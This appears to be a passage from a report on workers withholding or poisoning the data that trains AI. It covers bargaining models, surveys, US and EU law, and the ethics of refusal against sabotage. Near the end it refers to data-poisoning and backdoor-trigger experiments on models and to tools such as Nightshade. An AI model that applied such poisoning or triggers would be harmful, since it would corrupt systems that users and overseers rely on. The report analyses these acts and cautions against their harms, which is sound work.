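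Some checking by a trusted person may be unavoidable, but it needn't take much work. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt et al. (2016) proved that a manager can pick out nearly all the good items in a collection, with few bad ones among them, by rating a small number of items herself. That number doesn't grow as more raters join. To halve the share of bad items she will accept, she must rate roughly four times as many items.

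### Who should own the recordings?

An office worker whose screen recordings train an AI faces a different problem from a labeler. Her honest work may be easy to recognise and well paid today, but it lowers her wage later. In the bargaining model of Cullen and colleagues, this happens because the firm owns the AI and can use it even without a deal with her. They compared that situation with three alternatives.

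If nobody may use work data to train AI, workers have no reason to withhold anything, but the firm loses whatever the AI would have added. If each worker owns her data, she can refuse to let the firm use it. If the workers own their data together and bargain as one union, the firm gets neither their labour nor their data unless they reach a deal.

Suppose a firm has three workers who can each produce 10 units in a period, and workers get half of whatever a deal adds. If all three reveal everything, the AI can produce 15 units in each job. The table gives the results for the later period.

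| Rule | Output per job | Wage per worker | Firm's income per job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No use of work data | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual ownership, all know the same things | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Individual ownership, each knows something different | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Collective ownership | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Individual ownership of data restores full contribution because a worker who refuses a deal takes her data with her, so what she revealed earlier can't strengthen the firm's bargaining position against her. If her data improves the AI, the firm has more to lose without it and may pay her more.

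But she has no control over her colleagues' data. When all three know the same things, their recordings train an equally good AI without hers, and it produces 15 units in her job whether or not she agrees. A deal with her adds nothing, so she gets nothing. The same is true of each colleague. Each sale weakens the other sellers, and no seller takes that harm into account.

This depends on how similar the workers' knowledge is. In the third row, each worker's recordings raise the AI's output from 10 to 15 units in each of the three jobs. A deal with her is therefore worth 15 units to the firm, and she gets half. A specialist whose knowledge nobody shares can do well by selling alone, while a call-centre agent who handles the same complaints as fifty others probably can't.

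Cullen and colleagues prove that when at least three equally skilled workers have perfectly interchangeable data, individual ownership of that data leaves them all worse off than having no AI. This holds even if the workers have all the bargaining power, because there is nothing left to bargain over. Joint bargaining avoids the problem because the firm can't use one worker's data to do without another's. If the AI raises total output, the workers and the firm then both do better than they would under a ban.

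### What a real union would have to solve

The union in this model has no internal disputes and threatens to withdraw completely. Neither is likely to be true of a real union.

In a hypothetical union of two workers, one can produce 20 units and the other 5. Without AI, they earn 10 and 2.5. An AI that copies the better worker can produce 18 units in either job, so the firm's output rises from 25 to 38 and the union gets 19. If the two share it equally, each gets 9.5, and the better worker, whose skill made the AI valuable, earns slightly less than before. The union could instead give her 14 and her colleague 5, leaving both better off, but they would have to agree on the split. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in skill could cause serious friction.

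Equal shares also give people little reason to make an effort. In a union of 100, a member who writes down a procedure that adds one unit to the firm's output would get 0.005 units. This problem doesn't arise in the model because it assumes that hiding knowledge takes effort and revealing it takes none. That may be reasonable for an automatic screen recording, but not for a careful written explanation.

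The firm may also have other sources of data. In the three-worker example, suppose it could buy an AI trained elsewhere that produces 12 units per job. A deal with the union would then add only 3, and each worker would get 1.5, far less than the 5 she would earn with no AI. The firm might also have recordings from before the union existed. The model assumes that when talks fail, the firm stops benefiting from the workers' data. If the firm has already trained an AI on that data, this holds only if somebody makes it withdraw the AI or retrain it without the recordings.

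The legal basis is uncertain too, because employers provide the computers, software and confidential information that go into the recordings.

### What workers say they want

In their 2025 experiment, Cullen and colleagues asked participants who had watched the video about AI training what they thought of the three policies. They write that about 70% favoured individual ownership, although their chart shows a lower figure.

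| Policy | Would like it | Would dislike it |
|---|---:|---:|
| No use of work data to develop AI | 45.7% | 8.1% |
| Individual ownership | 63.8% | 6.5% |
| Collective ownership | 46.0% | 16.6% |

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 2026 version of the paper also found that workers preferred individual ownership. That policy may leave them with none of the gain. Workers may not have considered that their colleagues would be selling too. They may also have sensible reasons to distrust a group decision, such as wanting to keep private some data that their colleagues would sell.

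About 69% of respondents wouldn't accept any pay cut to get a policy they supported. Almost 10% would give up at least a tenth of their pay for individual ownership, compared with 8% for collective ownership and 6% for restrictions on AI development.

Song and colleagues asked their 61 professionals how seven conditions would affect their willingness to contribute knowledge, on a scale from 1 (much less willing) to 7 (much more willing), with 4 meaning no change. The conditions were consent, continuing control, credit, payment, human oversight of high-stakes uses, protection against being replaced, and protection against having their knowledge used in performance reviews. All seven averaged above 4.

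Control and credit mattered more to people who would be sharing with AI systems than to those sharing with other professionals. The ability to review, correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution averaged 6.0 in the AI group and 5.3 in the human group, and receiving credit averaged 6.1 and 5.0. The differences for payment and for protection against replacement were not statistically significant, though people in the AI group brought up their jobs more often in their own words. One asked for "formal commitments that automated systems will not be used to replace human roles".

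These conditions can conflict. One participant wanted accurate credit and a notification whenever somebody used her contribution, while another wanted to stay anonymous. Song and colleagues suggest that an organisation could keep a private record of who contributed what and let each person decide whether to show their name. Santy and colleagues warn against relying on pay alone and point out that sites such as Wikipedia use badges and reputation to recognise unpaid contributors.

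Some of these conditions are also hard to honour. A worker can withdraw what she contributed to a file of instructions that an agent reads before a task, because her employer can delete the file. But once a model has trained on her recordings, deleting them does not change the model. Consent also means little if the employer records everyone automatically or makes contributing part of the job. Song and colleagues therefore recommend binding limits on what an organisation can do with the material, and a role for workers or their representatives before it adds new uses.

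The ratings measure what people think would make them more willing to share, so they don't show that people would share more under these conditions or that what they shared would be better.

### What employers and unions have tried

The best-known agreement covers film and television. According to Cullen and colleagues, the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA won contract terms in 2023 that stop studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. The union negotiated the terms collectively, but each actor can refuse only the use of their own performances. This may suit actors better than most workers. A studio that wants a digital copy of a particular star needs recordings of that star, whereas a company automating its help desk can use another agent's calls if one refuses.

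No one seems to have published data on whether the agreement made actors more willing to be recorded or changed what they earned from it.

An employer could also promise office workers a share of an AI's revenue, but they would have to trust the employer's figures for what the AI earned and how much of that came from their data. The Lancashire cotton spinners, by contrast, could check their pay against an agreed list.

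Data cooperatives and unions remain mostly proposals. *Data Unions*, a law review article about consumers and online platforms, argues that one person's data is worth almost nothing alone but a great deal when pooled. It calls for elected organisations that would hold members' data and negotiate over its use. Unlike many supporters of the idea, it opposes making payment the goal, because paying people could encourage them to hand over more data and so lose more control. If a union's income depended on selling data, this could happen even to a worker who joined to protect her job.

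A trial at a large consulting firm may soon provide better evidence. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a registered study in which the firm invited about 5,000 employees, in roughly 300 teams, to create AI agents trained on their own expertise. Half of the teams, chosen at random, learned that employees could gain recognition, better promotion prospects and intellectual property they could take with them if they left, while the other half heard nothing about these rewards.

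The firm also told a random half of the employees that it might combine similar agents. It told the rest that it wouldn't, so those employees would be competing to build the best agent. Employees could make their decision depend on how many colleagues with similar expertise signed up. Their choices should show whether people contribute more readily when others do, as the bargaining model predicts.

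The firm made the offer in July and August 2026, and the study runs until July 2027. The researchers expect only 10% to 20% of employees to respond. Even if the rewards work, the study can't separate the effect of recognition from that of promotion or portable property. The researchers will measure who signs up and how much time and effort people put in, but those measures won't show whether the agents contain people's best knowledge, because an employee could accept the credit and leave out the advice that makes her hard to replace.

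### Can payment work if the job is going to disappear?

The arithmetic alone doesn't rule out paying workers to be honest when the purpose of the AI is to remove their jobs, though some people think no payment could work. Suppose a claims handler earns $60,000 a year, could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and would have stayed in her job for another ten years. Losing it costs her $200,000. If an AI does her work for $10,000 a year, her employer saves $500,000 over those ten years. Ignoring interest, any payment between those two sums would leave both better off.

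But her employer may never offer her such a sum. If a colleague's recordings would do just as well, the employer can pay the colleague less instead. If it promises her yearly payments, it has a reason to stop them once it has the AI. If it pays everything in advance, she has no financial reason to make the recordings carefully, so it would have to hold back part of the money until it had tested them.

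Paying the people who supply the data also leaves out most of the workers the AI harms. An AI laboratory might pay 100 claims handlers generously for demonstrations, then sell the finished agent to insurers that employ 50,000 others. The 100 have a strong reason to do good work, but the others get nothing, and any who label data for the same laboratory may still want the agent to fail. Compensating them would take an agreement across the occupation or public support for people who lose their jobs.

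Money may not cover the whole loss either. Someone who values her profession, or who objects to machines doing it, might refuse $500,000 as readily as $200,000.

A job guarantee deals with her fear more directly, and an employer can offer one if it wants the AI to help its staff handle more claims. If it wants to use the AI to close the department, a guarantee would defeat the purpose. The employer could then promise retraining or a different post, but it couldn't honestly promise that her recordings won't be used to replace her.

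## Is it lawful, and is it right, to withhold or spoil training data?

People who openly refuse to supply training data usually break no law, but a US employer can often fire staff who refuse while doing the rest of their job. Deliberately spoiling data is legally riskier, because it can breach a contract and may count as fraud or computer misuse. Few courts have considered any of these acts in connection with AI. Morally, open refusal is easier to defend than secret poisoning, which can injure people outside the dispute.

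### Employees in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. It doesn't cover supervisors or independent contractors. The table shows how the Act's general rules would apply to office workers whose employer records their screens to train AI. No court seems to have decided such a case.

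| What the employees do together | Can the employer usually fire them for it? |
|---|---|
| Sign a petition against the recording | No |
| Walk out once and stay out until it ends | No, but it can hire replacements |
| Walk out for an hour every day | Yes |
| Keep working but switch off the recorder against orders | Probably |
| Agree to work slowly or hold back their skill | Yes, if it can prove this |
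| Feed the recorder false data | Yes, and it may also sue |

Meta's staff chose a petition, which more than 1,800 of them signed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that their petition and flyers cited the Act. The National Labor Relations Board's guidance, *Concerted Activity*, lists petitions and joint approaches to the media among the things an employer can't punish. Employees can lose this protection by making statements they know to be false.

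They can also strike. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled that a company couldn't fire workers who had walked out of a freezing workshop, even though they had no union. The NLRB's *The Right to Strike* explains that people who strike for better conditions remain employees, but that the employer may replace them. A strike usually loses its protection if it breaks a no-strike clause. A union at a hospital must give at least 10 days' written notice before striking.

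In a data strike, people often keep doing their jobs and withhold only the data. US lawyers call refusing some duties while performing the rest a partial strike, and the Act doesn't protect it. *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, cites a 1999 decision in which the labor board found that teaching fellows at Yale were unprotected when they refused to hand in students' final grades. Employees who switch off a recorder could argue that their case is different because recording is a condition they work under, not a task they perform. But if their employer has ordered them to leave it on, they would still be disobeying an instruction while continuing to work.

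Slowdowns are unprotected too, according to *Labor Board Confirms Employees Uniform Protest Is Protected Activity* by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Employees are therefore safer if they stop work altogether than if they keep working and hold back their best knowledge. But repeated short strikes may also lose protection. This exception began with a 1949 case about 27 stoppages in five months, and OnLabor's *Making Bad Law Worse* argues that the labor board has stretched it too far.

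A tactic can be unprotected and still be legal. In 1960, the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which insurance agents had pressured their company during contract talks, partly by refusing to follow its reporting procedures. According to *Labor Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, the court held that a union can use such pressure and still bargain in good faith. The company could discipline the agents, but the labor board couldn't order the union to stop.

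Sabotage can also lead to a lawsuit. Drivers at the concrete company Glacier Northwest went on strike while some of their trucks were full of wet concrete, and part of it hardened and became useless. The company sued the union for destroying its property. In 2023, the Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed by eight votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Glacier Northwest, Inc. v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That the National Labor Relations Act Does Not Preempt* quotes the court's finding that the union "took affirmative steps to endanger Glacier's property". An employer could compare a poisoned dataset to the ruined concrete, but it would first have to persuade a court that bad data is damaged property. In *Supreme Court rules against union over strike liability*, Block warns that unions may call fewer strikes for fear of such claims.

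### Contractors

A freelance labeler who hasn't promised a fixed amount of work can turn down tasks, although the platform may stop offering her any. If she accepts a task and deliberately gives wrong answers, she has probably broken her contract. The company could refuse to pay, close her account and sue for its losses. To win substantial damages, it would have to show that her answers harmed the model, but the methods for tracing a fault to one person's data are unreliable.

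Freelancers who refuse work as a group face another risk in the US, where competition law can treat them as rival businesses fixing a price. In 1983, about 100 self-employed lawyers in Washington, DC, stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal.

Antitrust law has an exception for labor disputes, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico, although they were independent contractors. The court asked whether the jockeys were seeking better pay for their labor or a higher price for goods. Under that test, labelers who demand more per hour have a better defense than photographers who jointly withhold existing pictures. The argument over whether data is a kind of labor could therefore have legal consequences.

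EU competition law is more favorable to some freelancers. Under European Commission guidelines from 2022, self-employed people who work alone and are in a similar position to employees can make collective agreements about their working conditions. People who work through digital labor platforms can qualify.

### Who owns a record of someone's work?

A US employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their job. A log of clicks consists mostly of facts, which copyright doesn't protect, but the employer controls the log because it holds the files. *Data Unions* describes how online platforms use contracts and trade-secret law to gain something close to ownership of their users' data. Employers can use the same tools. When a worker changes jobs, she can generally take her ordinary skills with her but not her old employer's recordings of them.

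Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026) carries a Reuters report that US workers have few protections against employer surveillance. California is a partial exception because its privacy law lets employees of larger companies ask to see their personal data and have it deleted, though companies can refuse on many grounds.

In the EU, people have rights over their personal data, whoever owns the files. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis for using that data. Consent is a weak basis at work, because an employee may be afraid to refuse. If the employer relies on its "legitimate interests", an employee can object, and the employer must stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers. She can then demand that it erase the data. RTÉ suggests that workers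 begin by asking for a copy of what their employer holds, because a refusal can serve as evidence in a complaint.

These rights are harder to use if nobody can find one person's data. Meta told staff it would separate its recordings from employees' identities, and so couldn't look up or delete an individual's data. The recorder ran only on US employees' computers, but it also captured emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent them. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that feeding a work chat into an AI model was incompatible with the purpose the company had collected it for. Meta said it was committed to complying with the law.

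Erasing the recordings does not change a model already trained on them. European data protection regulators said in December 2024 that they could order a company to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data, depending on the case.

### What European works councils can block

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can therefore delay a recording programme and negotiate limits on it, but it can't veto it outright.

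A German works council's power over workplace software depends on what the employer can see. In 2024, a Hamburg court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer had no access to what they typed. A tool that sends every click to the employer would be a much clearer case of monitoring. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer couldn't use keystroke-logging records to justify a dismissal if it had no specific suspicion of the worker beforehand.

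French employers must consult their works council but don't need its agreement. In 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools because it had started using them before the consultation ended. Italy is stricter about recording employees. It explicitly forbids logging their actions, the law professor Valerio De Stefano says in heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*.

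Most of these rules protect privacy, but an employer could protect everyone's privacy and still use the recordings to cut jobs. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, described Meta's aim as "pooling together the labor of workers". Carolan (2026) points out in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* that neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act was designed for workers whose data trains their replacements.

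### Users and authors

People who post online can also use the GDPR to object to AI training on their posts. Before Meta began training AI on public posts by adults in the EU in 2025, it gave users a form for objecting. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training altogether, but the court refused, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

A 2019 EU copyright directive gives authors a separate right to reserve their work from text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in material. Unless the copyright holder has reserved that use, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for mining. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations can ignore the reservation when they mine data for scientific research.

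A photographer tested these rules by suing LAION, a German nonprofit that had included his picture in a dataset for training AI. The website displaying the picture had a ban on automated copying, written in ordinary English. In December 2025, an appeal court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, finding that the ban wasn't machine-readable when LAION copied the picture in 2021. Only the copyright holder can opt out, so an employee usually can't use this right to withhold reports that belong to her employer. The US has no equivalent opt-out, and courts there decide whether copying for AI training is "fair use".

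### When could poisoning be a crime?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also forbids sending information to a computer in order to damage it without authorisation, and "damage" includes harm to the integrity of data. In 2011, a federal appeals court allowed the homebuilder Pulte to sue a union under the act for organising a flood of phone calls and emails after the company fired a worker.

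A labeler has permission to send in ratings, so she could argue that even bad ones are authorised. In an English case, a teenager sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him, and his lawyers argued that anyone with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court ruled in 2006 that this consent didn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that permission to rate answers doesn't cover ratings intended to break the model.

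The argument is weaker against an artist who alters pictures on her own website with a tool such as Nightshade, because she sends nothing to the developer, whose program copies the pictures from her site. But intent may matter, and the people behind Poison Fountain have publicly said they want to cause damage.

Fraud is a more obvious charge against someone who lies to get paid. In 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction of a contractor who had won work by lying about his suppliers, even though his customer received the repairs it paid for. A labeler who invents a medical degree, or promises honest ratings while already planning to falsify them, could therefore face a fraud charge. One who starts honestly and later becomes careless has probably only broken her contract.

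There seems to be no public judgment against a worker or protester for poisoning training data. In one of the closest cases, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sued a former intern in 2024 for eight million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of sabotaging its model training by tampering with code rather than data.

### What could justify holding back?

Workers can point first to how little choice they have. Carolan reports that when Meta employees asked whether they could opt out of recording, the company replied that there was "no opt-out on your work-provided laptop". Meta was also preparing to lay off a tenth of its workforce. Carolan uses the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa's term "captured capital" for data that firms take from workers who have no real choice and then use to automate their jobs.

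An employer might answer that staff agreed to do their work on its computers and have always had to let it see the results. This argument is stronger against some workers than others. A labeler knows from the start that she is training AI, and the company pays her to do it well. An accountant who took her job ten years ago couldn't have agreed to train a replacement that nobody had yet imagined. The labeler can still say that she needed the money, but that is a better reason to leave or ask for more than to take the pay and falsify the work.

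Workers may also say they have no other way to bargain. The Nation (2025) described Ricardo Levario, who worked on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. He filed a whistleblower complaint with its parent company and lost his job by 1 pm the following Monday. LeClercq (2025), in *Labor Strife and Peace*, argues that US workers without a union have gradually lost legal protection for protesting. Employers may refuse to discuss AI with workers who do have a union. Rutgers University's *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power* describes research that found AI has an "ambiguous status as a subject of bargaining".

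Open protest is sometimes useful. When Meta suspended its recording programme, it indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. The suspension followed a data leak, so it is hard to tell how much the staff's petition achieved. The staff also had skills and press attention that a labeler working alone lacks. Their success weakens the claim that sabotage is the only option, but mainly for people in a similar position.

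Whether a labeler spoils her ratings or cooperates, she affects her colleagues. If she spoils them, the company may watch everyone more closely and wrongly dismiss honest workers. If she records everything she knows, she can help to lower her colleagues' wages. She can at least avoid making others take the blame for something she did in secret.

### A test case: the nurses' advice line

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to take over its telephone advice line. Each year, 200 callers have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurses recognise it in 160 of them, partly from signs that aren't in any manual. The table gives invented results for four choices the nurses could make.

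| What the nurses do | What the hospital does | Sepsis cases recognised |
|---|---|---:|
| Record all they know | Uses the model | 180 |
| Refuse openly | Keeps nurses on the phones | 160 |
| Quietly leave out the unwritten signs | Uses the model, unaware of the gap | 120 |
| Label sepsis as flu | Uses the model, unaware of the fault | 40 |

Open refusal has a downside here, because a good model would have recognised 20 more cases. The nurses can reply that they don't owe the hospital every possible improvement, and that the hospital could still get this one by offering better terms. Open refusal also deceives nobody about what the model can recognise, so the hospital can decide whether it is safe to use.

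Quiet withholding takes that decision away. A nurse might treat today's callers as well as ever but not explain how she recognised the danger. Keeping that to herself isn't a lie, but it becomes harder to defend if she says her account is complete, or if she knows the hospital will soon rely on the model. She could protect patients without giving up her knowledge by warning the hospital that the recordings leave out important signs.

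The nurse who labels sepsis as flu is doing something different in kind, because she makes a false statement that she needs the hospital to believe, and her plan works only by making the model fail patients. The hospital may have treated her terribly, but the patients didn't cause that and can't give her what she wants. She might answer that she would reveal the fault before anyone used the model. That would reduce the danger, but she may not be able to control when the hospital releases the model or who else gets a copy.

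The three acts differ in how well they would work if everyone knew about them. Open refusal works better when people know, since its purpose is to put pressure on the hospital. Quiet withholding might still work if discovered, because the hospital still couldn't extract what the nurses know. Poisoning fails as soon as the hospital finds and removes the false labels.

A fair judgement of a secret act has to consider both the deception and who is likely to get hurt. Fans who secretly coordinate their playlists to promote a singer may do almost no harm, but a nurse who silently leaves out a warning sign could cause a death.

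### Protest or attack?

Researchers use very different words for some of these acts. In both the résumé experiment and the 250-document experiment, researchers trained a model to link a rare feature to a planned response.

| What happens | Research on collective action | Research on security |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the training data | A participant contributes | An attacker poisons |
| The data contains a rare feature | Signal | Trigger |
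| The model responds as planned | The group succeeds | The attack succeeds |

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents coordinated playlist changes as a way to "counter power imbalances" and help emerging artists. A security researcher at the streaming service might call the same changes manipulation of its recommendations.

Each vocabulary draws attention to different people. Security researchers usually measure what happens to the model and its users, whatever the grievance of the person who changed the data. Researchers on collective action measure whether a group gets what it wants, so they can overlook losses to outsiders unless they measure those too, as in the playlist study.

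The words also cover both a real group and an imitation of one. Sixty fans could each add the same song to a playlist, or one promoter could do it through 60 false accounts. The model would learn the same thing from both, even though the fans are expressing a real preference through their own playlists and the promoter has invented 60 people.

A job site that finds the same odd mark in a thousand résumés has good reason to remove the mark, whoever put it there. But if the site bans the freelancers who added it as attackers without asking why they did it, it may never learn that its model had been giving them the wrong tags, which lost them work.
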